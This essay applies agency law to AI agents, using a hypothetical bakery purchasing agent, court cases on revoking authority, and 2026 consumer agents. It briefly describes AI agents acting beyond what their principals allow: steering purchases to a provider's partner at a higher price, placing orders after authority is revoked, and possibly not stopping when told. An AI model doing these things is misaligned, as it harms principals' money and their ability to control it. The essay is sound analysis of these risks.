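# Revocable delegation to AI agents, and whether authority can be reclaimed despite contract and code

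## What is handed over when an AI agent decides for someone

Delegation is revocable when the party that grants it can end it before it expires. People have long delegated to employees, brokers and lawyers, and the law has long had rules for taking that authority back. People now also delegate to AI agents, software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. These agents buy, pay, negotiate and manage, and their users usually assume they can take back control of the decisions. But a person who delegates hands over several things at once, and does not regain them all at the same time.

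In a hypothetical example, a bakery owner lets an AI agent buy flour and packaging, spending up to €20,000 a month. The agent can log in to the bakery's bank account and its suppliers' ordering portals, and it has delegated freight booking to a second AI agent, or sub-agent. The bakery has a 24-month contract with the company that supplies the agent. The arrangement works well enough for seven months. Then two deliveries in a row contain a cheaper flour that the bakers dislike, and on a Monday at 10:00 the owner decides she wants to do the buying herself again.

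### Who is involved

The bakery is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and the owner speaks for it. The company that supplies and runs the agent is the provider. The mill, the packaging firm, the hauliers and the bank are third parties, with whom the agent deals on the bakery's behalf. The freight sub-agent makes the arrangement a delegation chain, in which an agent passes part of its authority to further agents. The owner may not have chosen the sub-agent or known that it existed.

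Lawyers define an agent more narrowly. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) take their definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the principal agrees to let the agent represent it and keeps control over how the agent does so. The agent also consents, and must then work for the principal's benefit and not its own. Software does not fit this definition because it cannot consent in the legal sense, and it has no money or liberty to lose if it misbehaves. Riedl and Desai therefore use agency law as a guide to the problems that AI agents raise, without claiming that the agents are the legal equals of human ones. The bakery's owner can type "stop" to the agent, and it may well stop, but only the provider and the third parties can owe her something or claim something from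 her.

The provider's interests may differ from the bakery's. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The shopper might never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The bakery's provider could have a similar deal with a mill. The provider also earns its fee for as long as the agent runs, and it may be the only party able to switch the agent off.

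### Authority, access and capacity

The owner handed over authority, which entitled the agent to act for the bakery. Actual authority rests on what the principal has told the agent it may do. No principal spells everything out, so the law adds implied authority to do whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to need. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. An agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the post has been unreliable, has probably stayed within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has not, and owes the principal the $50 difference. Software has to infer the same unstated limits, and Riedl and Desai also mention a real shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

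The bakery's agent kept its spending under €20,000, and nobody had told it which flour to buy, so choosing the cheaper one was probably within its authority. The owner has changed her mind rather than caught the agent breaking a rule. A power to take decisions back is of little use if it works only when the agent has done wrong.

Access is a separate matter, and means holding credentials that work, such as the bank login and the passwords for the supplier portals. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for an industry group that develops standards for digital identity, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system is able to do from what it has a legitimate right to do. A human employee usually knows that holding the key to the cash box is not permission to empty it. Software has that restraint only if somebody builds it in. Otherwise, Bucci and Lu write, "systems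 act to the limits of what they can do". They also point out that a credential carries less information than the permission behind it. The bank's computer can check that the agent's login is valid and that the payment is under the limit. It cannot check whether the owner wanted the agent to buy only flour and packaging, or whether she changed her mind about even those at 10:00 this morning.

The bakery can also lose capacity, the ability to do the work, even though the owner never signed it over. Suppose the clerk who used to do the purchasing left in the spring, and the mill's current prices, the reorder dates and the name of the haulier who will deliver before dawn are now only in the agent's records. The bakery has then lost its fallback capacity, which is the people, skills, data and tools it would need to do the work without the agent. Even if the owner recovered authority and access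 by noon, the bakery might still have no flour on Thursday because nobody there could arrange the delivery.

Any of the three can end while the others continue. If the bank redesigns its login page, the agent may lose access but keep its authority. If the owner sends the provider a letter of termination but forgets to remove the agent's access to the supplier portals, the agent loses its authority but can still use the portals. The mill may keep filling the agent's orders in good faith because it reasonably believes, from the bakery's past conduct, that the agent may still place them. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and the owner cannot end it just by telling the agent to stop.

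### Revocation and what resembles it

A principal revokes authority they granted by ending it before it expires. Several other acts look much like revocation to the owner.

| Act | At the bakery | What is still in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The owner ends the agent's authority to buy, seventeen months early | Orders that the agent placed before 10:00; perhaps the provider's fee |
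| Expiry | The 24 months run out and nobody renews | Any login that nobody set to lapse on the same day |
| Suspension | The owner pauses the agent until Wednesday | The whole grant, ready to resume |
| Overriding one decision | The owner cancels this week's flour order and rings the old mill | The agent's authority over next week's order |
| Undoing an effect | The mill collects the unwanted flour and refunds the price | The agent's authority to order the same flour again |

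A suspended agent keeps its grant of authority, so anyone able to restart it can do so on the same terms as before. Suspension is probably the easiest measure to mistake for revocation, because the agent stops acting in both cases.

Shutting an agent down ends its operation, whereas revoking its mandate ends its entitlement to act for a principal. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates this revocable mandate from the operational control of whoever keeps the agent running. Different parties can hold these two powers, as in Ferreira's example of a vendor that operates an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. Ferreira calls the party that keeps the agent running the "owner", which in the bakery's case would be the provider and not the woman who owns the bakery. She can revoke the mandate, but she cannot shut down a machine in the provider's data centre. The provider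 can shut it down for its own reasons and without asking her, and the mandate she granted would still stand. A shutdown would not necessarily stop the sub-agent, which could keep booking lorries after the flour orders had stopped.

Revocation also applies only to future actions. If the agent sent a payment at 9:58, ending its authority at 10:00 does not bring the money back, and the principal needs a refund, a cancelled order or help from the bank. Cases are harder when the principal withdraws authority while an action is running. Bucci and Lu describe this as an unavoidable race between revoking and acting, and they want the parties to agree in advance whether such an action may finish and how to record the outcome.

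### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

The owner has promised the provider 24 months, so may she do this at all? That is really two questions, and the standard tool for separating them comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor. In "Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning" (1913), he objected that judges and lawyers used the word "right" for four different things.

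A right in the strict sense is a claim on somebody else, who has a matching duty. For example, the mill has a right to its price, and the bakery has a duty to pay it. A privilege is the absence of a duty. The owner has the privilege of baking rye bread on Tuesdays because she has no duty to anyone not to. A power is the ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act, as when the owner creates a contract by accepting the mill's offer. The person whose position the act can change has what Hohfeld called a liability, meaning exposure to the change rather than a debt. An immunity is freedom from another's power.

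One of Hohfeld's examples of exercising a legal power was appointing an agent. The principal gives the agent powers over the principal's legal position, such as the power to bind the principal to a purchase. The principal also exercises a power by revoking that authority. The power to revoke is the legal ability to end the agent's authority, whether or not doing so breaks a promise. The "right to revoke" is the freedom to end it without breaching any duty or owing damages. Hohfeld's stricter term for this freedom is "privilege", but "right" is more common.

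A person can have the legal power to do something she has no right to do. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has promised one neighbour not to sell to another. The landowner can still sell, and the sale will transfer the land even though it breaks the promise. Hohfeld distinguished between the legal power, the privilege of using it, and the physical ability to do what using it requires.

All three matter at the bakery. Suppose first that the contract lets the bakery cancel at any time without a fee. The owner then has both the power and the right. Suppose instead that the bakery promised to leave its purchasing to the agent for the full term. At 10:00 the owner informs the provider, the bank and the suppliers that the agent no longer acts for the bakery. Under the general rule of agency law the authority ends, and the bakery may owe the provider damages: she had the power without the right.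 (The law does withhold the power in some cases, chiefly where the authority protects its holder's own separate interest, such as a loan.)

Once the 24 months have run out, the owner has both the power and the right to revoke the agent's authority, and nobody could object. Her notice would be legally valid but would change very little in practice, because only the agent has the current password for the mill's portal, the sub-agent has opened accounts with hauliers that nobody at the bakery has listed, and nobody on the staff has ordered flour in two years.

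The owner may also be able to stop the agent even when she has no right to. She may be able to call the bank and have it block the agent's payments within five minutes, regardless of what she promised or who holds the authority. For many principals, revocation will in practice mean making that call, and the parties will argue about their rights later, when they dispute the invoice.

### What people hand over in late 2026

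A bakery's purchasing agent goes only a little beyond what companies already sell to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, a post of September 29, 2026, launched "always-on agents" called dots. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works through the apps its user connects, and the user sets goals and decides what the dot may do on its own. On December 2, the company opened dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or it finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves.

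Meta launched its rival, Muse, in the United States on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). It can also order groceries and call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Most of this comes from launch material, so it is better evidence of what the companies offer than of what people have handed over.

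For a user who wants to take authority back, OpenAI's instructions separate several of the acts in the table above. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a user can pause a dot at any time, which is a suspension. For apps connected to ChatGPT in general, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes approval prompts, where choosing "Deny" stops one action. A settings menu, running from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", determines how often these prompts appear. A nervous user might choose a stricter setting, but OpenAI warns that doing so "does not disconnect the app or revoke access already granted".

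To end the access, the user opens Settings, picks Apps or Plugins, selects the app and chooses "Disconnect". According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, this stops only future access through that one account. Other connected accounts can remain active, as can connections that a workplace administrator manages. Conversations, saved files and memories remain until the user deals with them separately, and OpenAI also advises checking the outside service's controls.

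Since December 2, a dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Bucci and Lu warn more generally that a system that checks authority only when a session opens may let actions through after the authority has gone. At OpusDNS, an internet domain service, an access token (a digital credential that lets software use an account within stated limits) keeps working until it expires, even if the user has signed out.

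So a dot's user who wants everything back has to disconnect each account, clear the cookies and look through whatever the dot has saved. That is tedious but possible, and the user usually hasn't promised anyone to keep the dot for two years and can usually still compare internet bills without it. The bakery's owner faces more obstacles. Does her revocation take effect if the bakery has promised not to revoke? Can she make it work in practice if the agent's permissions sit in code that nobody, including the provider, can stop? What happens to the orders and payments that were already in progress at 10:00? And if she regains her full authority, can a bakery that has come to depend on the agent still buy flour without it?

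## The legal power to withdraw authority, even in breach of contract

Under the common law of agency, the bakery's owner can end the agent's authority after seven months, despite having promised to keep it in place for 24, and the provider can only claim damages.

The American version of the rule is in section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Actual authority ends when the principal communicates a revocation to the agent, even if the two had agreed otherwise. The revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, so an unsent letter from the owner changes nothing. The principal needs no reason to revoke, and the agent can give up the authority on the same terms. Under section 3.09, authority can also lapse without a revocation, when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the bakery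 burned down, for example, the agent would have no authority to buy flour once it knew of the fire.

Calling an agent's authority "irrevocable" does not by itself stop the principal from revoking it, although lawyers often write such clauses. In Adams Drafting's *Coupled with an Interest*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams counted 326 agreements, filed with the US securities regulator in a single month, that mentioned a power of attorney, a document by which one person authorises another to act. Of these, 133 described the power as "coupled with an interest", the traditional phrase for authority that protects its holder's own stake in something. Adams admitted that he had not known what the phrase meant, and advised drafters who only wanted to prevent revocation to write "irrevocable" instead. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as reporter (in effect, chief drafter) for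 the Restatement, replied in a comment that this would not work, because the principal could still revoke the authority, even in breach of contract, unless the holder had such a stake.

### Why a promise does not keep the authority alive

Someone who sells a field and regrets it cannot take it back by offering the buyer damages. Why should authority be different? DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, starts from what an agent is. With the Restatement's definition of actual authority added, the argument runs as follows:

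1. An agent extends the principal's legal personality and does not replace it. When the agent orders flour, the bakery has bought flour.
2. The consequences fall on the principal and can be grave, so the principal must keep control for as long as the relationship lasts. That includes the power to give new instructions halfway through.
3. The agent must therefore follow what the principal wants at the time the agent acts. The Restatement tests actual authority at that moment, by asking whether the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to take this action.
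4. A promise from seven months ago shows what the owner wanted seven months ago. An agent that has received her "stop" can no longer reasonably believe that she wants the order placed, so it has no authority to place it.

The promise still counts in contract law, where breaking it costs money. But it cannot stand in for the owner's consent today.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, would have objected to the premise that an agent is an extension of the principal. In "Agency" (1891), he treated the identity of principal and agent as a fiction that judges had carried too far. If the agent is an extension of the bakery only by legal fiction, it is hard to see how that fiction can justify anything. But the argument doesn't need the metaphor, because the bakery really does have to pay for the flour its agent orders.

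Holmes also gave a simpler explanation of the rule. In "The Path of the Law" (1897), he wrote that a duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it. On that view, agents are not a special case, since everyone who makes a contract may either perform or pay damages. This fits the bakery well enough but not the field, which a court will often order a reluctant seller to hand over. It also cannot explain why authority that secures a loan survives an attempt to revoke it.

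Hohfeld's scheme raises a harder problem. If the owner gave the agent a legal power, nothing in the concept of a power makes it revocable. Someone who is paid to keep an offer open for a month, for example, gives the buyer a power to accept and cannot withdraw it during that month. The owner might likewise be able to sell the provider immunity from revocation. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that an option to buy covers one known transaction at a known price, while purchasing authority exposes the bakery to any number of transactions that nobody has yet thought of. This is a good reason to keep open-ended authority revocable, but a much weaker one where the authority covers forty sacks at a fixed price.

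The preference for present wishes is also open to doubt. The promise expressed the owner's will too, and she may have made it to stop herself from changing suppliers while angry, much as the young Russian nobleman in Derek Parfit's example tries to bind his older self.

German law reaches a similar result without treating the agent as an extension of the principal. It separates the authority (*Vollmacht*) from the contract behind it. Under section 168 of the German Civil Code, a principal can revoke the authority while the contract continues, unless the contract indicates otherwise. The parties can therefore agree to make the authority irrevocable, but the courts still allow a principal to revoke it for a serious enough reason. The Commercial Code is stricter about the *Prokura*, a very broad commercial authority that a business gives to a senior manager. The business can revoke it at any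 time, whatever the contract says, but still owes the agreed pay. German law thus protects revocability most strongly where the authority is widest, which suggests that revocability depends more on the breadth of the authority than on any theory of legal personality.

### The hotel on St. John

The Third Circuit's *Government Guarantee Fund of the Republic of Finland v. Hyatt Corporation* (1996) concerned a manager who had tried hard to contract out of the rule. In March 1990 Hyatt agreed to run a struggling resort on St. John, in the US Virgin Islands, for 30 years. The agreement essentially let the owner end it only if Hyatt performed poorly. Hyatt had warned the owner that the hotel would need three to five years to reach its potential, and it took a low base fee, 1.5 percent of gross revenue, in return for a share of later cash flow. Skopbank, a Finnish bank that had lent about $120 million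 to build and run the resort, promised that Hyatt's agreement would survive a foreclosure as long as Hyatt was not in default.

The owner defaulted and the bank foreclosed. On March 20, 1995, 35 Acres Associates, a partnership of two Finnish companies that belonged to the bank, bought the hotel. Its lawyer wrote to Hyatt the next day that the partnership considered the agreement "void, terminated and/or expired". Hyatt stayed, with 25 years left on the agreement. In June the new owner wrote again and called Hyatt a trespasser.

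Hyatt argued that its brand, its expertise and the fees it had given up amounted to an investment, which its authority protected. The trial court disagreed, ruling that the agreement had "created a revocable agency that ended once 35 Acres gave notice" and that Hyatt had to leave. The appeal court affirmed that ruling, even though it took the facts in the light most favourable to Hyatt. Both sides had agreed to confine the appeal to the power to terminate, possession of the hotel and the handover. The judges therefore did not consider whether the termination was wrongful, which in Hohfeld's terms is a question of right rather than power.

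The remedy was an order to hand over the hotel and to "work together to effect a smooth transition". A similar order would help the bakery's owner, who needs price lists and passwords from the provider. But Hyatt obtained a stay of the judgment during the appeal, against bonds totalling $13 million, and did not leave until September 1996, eighteen months after the letter.

In *Gov't Guarantee Fund of the Republic of Finland v. Hyatt Corp* (1997), the new owner paid no damages for ending the agreement with Hyatt early. The trial judge, in the U.S. District Court of the Virgin Islands, dismissed Hyatt's remaining claims for breach of contract. Hyatt had withheld money that the agreement required it to pay over, and the owner was entitled to declare it in default. The case is therefore good authority for the power to revoke, but offers little guidance on the damages an owner might owe for using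 it.

It also fits DeMott's argument a little awkwardly. The concern for personal autonomy makes sense for a woman who no longer wants someone else to speak for her, but less so for a partnership of two companies that had owned a hotel for one day.

Managers in Hyatt's position also have a practical complaint, because they invest money and reputation early and earn them back over decades. McCarthy (2013), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight after several more owners had ousted their operators, described a debate over whether owners should have this power at all, given that management fees account for much of the value of hotel-brand companies. In theory, damages leave a manager no worse off if it can prove what 25 years of fees would have been worth, but this is difficult to prove.

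### What leaving would cost the bakery

The damages the bakery owes are easier to calculate. Suppose the provider charges the bakery €500 a month and spends €150 a month on computing and customer support to serve it. The usual measure of damages puts the provider where it would have been if the bakery had kept its promise. The provider loses seventeen months of fees but saves what it would have spent serving the bakery over that time.

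| | Per month | Over 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fees the provider loses | €500 | €8,500 |
| Costs the provider saves | €150 | €2,550 |
| Damages the bakery owes | €350 | €5,950 |

The provider must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. A human buyer who could serve only one bakery at a time would have to look for another, and the new salary would reduce the damages. Revenue from a new customer probably wouldn't reduce a software company's damages, because the company could have served both customers.

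If the owner leaves, she avoids €8,500 in fees but owes €5,950. That makes her €2,550 better off, the same amount the provider saves, before she pays anyone to do the buying. If she stays, the agent effectively costs her only an extra €150 a month, since she owes the other €350 either way. She should leave if the agent is now worth less than €150 a month to her, and after two bad deliveries it may well be doing her more harm than good.

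These figures assume that the provider met its obligations. If it had a secret deal with the mill that supplied the cheap flour, that could be a serious enough breach of the duty of loyalty to let the owner leave without paying for the remaining months. She might even have a claim of her own. But that duty binds agents, and it is not obvious that anyone in this arrangement is legally an agent.

### Who or what the owner is revoking

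In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes an apparent consensus that software is not an agent in law, and quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". But the comment begins with "at present", and Kolt lists scholars on both sides. Some would treat a program that does a human agent's job the same way as a human agent. Others reply that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. A compromise, which Kolt traces to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, is to apply agency law more readily the more autonomous the software is.

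If the agent is only a tool, its purchases are the bakery's own purchases. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, two parties' programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or looked at the terms. According to the drafters' comment, the necessary human intention comes from programming and using the machine. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which national legislatures may adopt. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party cannot rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

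Courts and tribunals have been unreceptive to users who try to avoid liability by blaming their software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Treating software as a tool can be harsher on the user than treating it as an agent. A human agent who goes beyond both actual and apparent authority does not bind the principal. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, sees this as a reason not to apply agency law to AI, because it would excuse users when their systems are furthest out of control. If the bakery's software is treated as a tool, telling it to stop has no legal effect of its own, and the bakery is still the buyer of any flour the software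 orders afterwards.

The provider might be the agent, even though its terms of service will probably deny it. DeMott explains that the parties' label does not settle the matter. If the agreement's purpose is to let one party take legally significant action on the other's behalf and under the other's control, a court will give no effect to a clause disclaiming agency. The provider runs the system that places the bakery's orders, which suggests agency. The provider would answer that it only rents out a tool, and that the owner gives the tool its instructions.

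One encouraging precedent for the owner is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites. A federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software to employers had acted as their agent to proceed, but did not decide whether the claim was correct. The claim also rested on anti-discrimination statutes, and DeMott warns that "agent" in a statute need not mean what it means at common law.

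So the revocation rule may apply to the provider, by analogy to the software, or to neither, but this hardly affects whether the owner can stop. If the provider is an agent, section 3.10 applies directly. Otherwise, the bakery has an ordinary contract for services, and courts seldom order a customer to keep using a service when money would compensate the supplier. In *Marriott v. Eden Roc* (2013), which McCarthy discusses, a New York appeal court similarly refused an injunction to keep Marriott managing a Miami Beach hotel, because the contract left so much to the manager's discretion that it was one for personal services. The bakery would owe about €5,950 in either case. If the provider is not an agent, however, the owner can't rely on the duty of loyalty or the argument about the mill's secret deal.

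Software may be less likely than a human agent to stop when its authority is revoked, which weakens the analogy between them. A human agent who learns of a revocation usually stops, partly because anyone who acts without authority may be personally liable. Kolt argues that financial penalties and social sanctions may not restrain an AI agent in the same way. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because an AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the transaction. They would build limits into the software and the interfaces through which the agent deals with sellers.

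### The order at 10:05

Suppose the owner revokes the agent's authority at 10:00, but the provider is slow, and at 10:05 the agent orders €1,600 worth of flour through the mill's portal. The mill has not heard about the revocation. The owner almost certainly has to pay. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised. The mill has filled the agent's orders for seven months, and the bakery has paid every invoice. If a court preferred to treat the agent as a tool, it would probably attribute the order to the bakery. The UNCITRAL exception for surprises would not help the owner either, since an order for flour would not surprise the mill.

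The classic English case is *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A husband had let his wife order goods from a tradesman on his credit, and then became insane. She kept ordering, and the tradesman, unaware of the illness, kept supplying her. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal held him liable. His insanity had ended her authority, but he had presented her to the tradesman as his agent, and the tradesman was entitled to rely on that until he heard otherwise. The husband could hardly have given notice while insane, so the rule does not depend on fault. The bakery's owner has a weaker excuse than the husband because the owner can give notice by telephone.

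Private limits do not protect her any better. DeMott explains that a principal's private restrictions on an agent have no effect against a third party to whom the principal has indicated otherwise. The mill does not know about the €20,000 monthly limit, so if the agent exceeded it with an order that looked normal, the bakery would probably owe the full price.

An old treatise, reproduced as Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority*, sets out whom a principal must tell when she withdraws an agent's authority. She must directly notify everyone who has dealt with the agent. A published announcement is enough for people who have not dealt with the agent but might be misled because they know of the agency, since nobody could write to all of them. These rules worked tolerably well when a merchant's agent called on a few dozen firms and the merchant could put a notice in the newspaper.

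An AI agent can contact far more firms than that. Suppose the bakery's agent has bought from twelve suppliers and asked another 230 for quotes. The twelve clearly need direct notice. A request for a quote is arguably a dealing too, so the careful course is to write to all 242. The only list of them is in the agent's records, which the owner may not be able to open when she needs it. A newspaper notice is a poor substitute when a supplier takes orders through a portal, because the notice won't stop the portal from accepting the agent's orders. Germany has long required businesses to record the end of a *Prokura* in a public register, and there are proposals for registries that would broadcast the revocation of an AI agent's authority to other machines.

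Even direct notice takes time to work. Suppose the owner emails the mill's sales office at 10:02, the portal accepts the order at 10:05, and a clerk opens the email at 10:40. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, notice to an organisation takes effect when it reaches the individual conducting the transaction, or when it would have reached them if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Because no individual conducted this transaction, a court would probably ask how quickly a well-run mill passes such a message to its ordering system. Expecting the mill to do so within three minutes seems unreasonable. If the agent ordered again on Tuesday afternoon, the mill would have a much weaker claim.

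The hauliers are in a different position, because the sub-agent hired them and the bakery has never communicated with them. Apparent authority must be traceable to something the principal said or did, and an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has authority to do so. The owner can therefore argue that she gave the hauliers no reason to believe the sub-agent was acting for her, but this argument may not protect her for long. Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a person who has notice that others wrongly believe someone is acting for her, and that they may change their position because of it, can become liable to them if she does not take reasonable steps to correct the mistake. The first haulier's invoice would probably give her that notice.

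After paying the mill, the owner can seek to recover the money from the provider. If the provider is her agent and had notice at 10:00, the order breached its duty to act within its authority, and she can claim the €1,600 less whatever the flour is worth to her. If the provider is only a software supplier, her claim depends on the contract. Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to resemble those for other software, which disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly. Under such terms, she may have to bear the cost of the unwanted flour herself.

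## When the law lets authority be made irrevocable

A principal can give up the power to revoke authority if that authority protects an interest its holder has apart from acting as agent. The usual example is a lender who has authority to sell the borrower's van if the borrower stops paying. That authority would be worthless if the borrower could cancel it on the day of the default.

The American Law Institute calls this kind of authority a power given as security. Under section 3.12 of the Restatement, the power takes the same form as ordinary authority, but the holder has it for its own benefit or a third person's. The power must protect a title to property or secure the performance of a duty other than those a principal owes to any agent. The holder must also receive it when the title or duty arises, or in exchange for something of value.

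Unless the parties agree otherwise, the creator then cannot revoke the power under section 3.13. The power ends when someone discharges the obligation, when using the power becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it benefits gives it up. In Hohfeld's terms, the holder has an immunity against revocation. DeMott's argument from the principal's present wishes does not apply, because the borrower gave the lender this power so that the lender could act even if the borrower later objected.

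### The lender who turned down a mortgage

The best-known American case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), concerned a lender who chose the wrong document. In January 1820 Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and offered him a mortgage or bill of sale on his interest in the *Nereus*, a brig then at sea. Their lawyer advised that an irrevocable power of attorney would be just as safe. They would also not have to change the ship's papers, and Hunt would not have to take possession when it returned. So Rousmanier authorised Hunt to sell three-quarters of the ship, repay himself from the proceeds and return the rest. In March Hunt lent another $700 against a schooner, the *Industry*, in the same way. Rousmanier died insolvent on May 6, having repaid $200. When the ships came home, Hunt tried to sell Rousmanier's interest in them, and the administrators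 of the estate forbade it.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that, while alive, Rousmanier could not have revoked Hunt's power to sell the ship, because it secured a debt, but that the power ended when Rousmanier died. Hunt was authorized to sign a bill of sale in Rousmanier's name, and no one can make a sale in the name of a dead person. A power outlasts the person who gave it only if it is "coupled with an interest", which Marshall took to mean an interest in the thing itself, not in the money from selling it. A mortgage or bill of sale would have given Hunt title along with the power to sell, so he could have sold the ship in his own name.

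The Court let Hunt go back and argue that everyone had misunderstood the law. He lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hunt v. Rhodes* (1828). The lawyer testified that while he was drafting the power, Hunt had repeatedly asked him whether he was certain it would be as safe as a mortgage. But Hunt had considered a mortgage and rejected it, and the judges would enforce only the bargain he had made. He had to share what was left with Rousmanier's other creditors.

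Hunt would probably win under the Restatement, which lets a power outlast its creator if the duty it secures survives, as a debt normally does. But courts still use versions of Marshall's test, which requires "an interest in the thing itself." That sounds like ownership, whereas the Restatement requires only that the power secure a separate duty. A provider that lends money to a bakery might therefore pass the Restatement's test and fail Marshall's.

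### Why the agent's own fee does not count

Neither test treats an agent's interest in earning fees as enough to make authority irrevocable. If it were enough, principals could revoke only the authority of unpaid agents. On Marshall's reasoning, the fee arises only when the agent uses the authority, so before then the authority has nothing to protect. The Restatement excludes the duties that a principal owes an agent as an agent, the most familiar of which is the duty to pay.

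Judge Deady applied this rule in *Oregon & W. Mortg. Sav. Bank v. American Mortg. Co* (1888) to a bank that lent a British company's money in the American Northwest and took its commission from the interest payments it collected. The company ended the arrangement on notice, as the contract allowed, and the bank claimed $25,713.72 in commissions on loans that were still outstanding. Deady ruled that the bank had no interest in the loans beyond what it could keep from money it had collected, so it had lost no property, though it might have lost a lucrative business.

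The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in a 2016 case that Mondaq's *The law of agency* describes. D&D Wines sold wine in Britain for Angove's, an Australian winemaker, and deducted its commission from what customers paid. Two days after D&D went into administration, a form of insolvency, Angove's withdrew D&D's authority to collect about $875,000 in unpaid invoices. Lord Sumption said that an agent's authority is irrevocable only if the parties agree that it is and it secures the agent's property or a debt owed to the agent personally. D&D's right to deduct its commission did not show that the parties had agreed to make its authority irrevocable.

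New South Wales has dropped the second condition for powers of attorney. Under a 2003 statute, the power only has to be described as irrevocable in the document and given for valuable consideration, meaning a real rather than token payment or promise in return. It then survives even the principal's bankruptcy or death, unless the document provides otherwise. Legislatures can therefore reverse the common-law rule, and an Australian provider might be able to obtain an immunity from revocation that an American one could not.

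### Votes and lost capacity

Company law allows irrevocable authority more readily for voting proxies, which are authority to vote someone else's shares. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a proxy can be irrevocable if the document says so and the holder has a sufficient interest. That interest can be in the company generally rather than in the shares. *Haft v. Haft* (1995) concerned a father who had transferred 57 percent of the voting shares in Dart Group to his son and kept a "lifetime" proxy to vote them. Chancellor Allen held that the father's position as chief executive was a sufficient interest. This is hard to reconcile with the rule about fees, because an ordinary agent who wants to keep a job gets no such protection.

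Delaware's courts compensate by reading these proxies narrowly. Laster (2022), in *Hawkins v. Daniel*, explained that the person voting the shares may not bear the loss from a bad vote, while the person who does bear it cannot take the votes back. The case began with Joseph Pike, who founded a venture to sell the abortion pill RU-486 in the United States and had not told his partners about a forgery conviction. To get him out quickly, they had him sign an irrevocable proxy in 1997 that gave three investors the votes of all 100 shares in the controlling company. More than twenty years later, one of the three argued that the proxy would also bind anyone who bought the shares. Laster disagreed because the document did not plainly say so, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed his ruling in *Daniel v. Hawkins* (Valihura, 2023).

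Laster described a proxy holder as an agent with an agent's duties. DeMott (2008), in *Irrevocable Proxies*, argues that an irrevocable proxy is not a common-law agency, because a true principal can always end the relationship. A holder who is not an agent may not owe an agent's duty of loyalty, so someone who gives up the power to revoke may also lose some protection against misuse of the authority.

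A durable power of attorney survives the principal's loss of mental capacity, but she can revoke it while she is well. Ordinarily, as in *Drew v Nunn*, losing capacity ends the agent's authority, which is inconvenient for people who appoint someone because they expect to become ill. Section 3.08 of the Restatement allows a written document to keep the authority in force. Once the principal has lost capacity, only someone else can revoke it, usually a court or a guardian. The authority still ends when she dies. In comments published by Adams Drafting, DeMott wrote that there are no "super-durable" powers of attorney.

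### Maryland's exception for hotels

After losing a series of cases like Hyatt's, hotel managers sought legislation. According to Akerman's *Leisure Law Insider* (2023), they successfully lobbied Maryland for a statute that no other American state has. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 603* (2004) covers agreements to run retirement communities and hotels with more than 30 rooms. These agreements prevail over conflicting agency law. A 40-year term is enforceable in full unless the contract allows an earlier exit, and a court may order the owner to perform the agreement instead of just paying damages.

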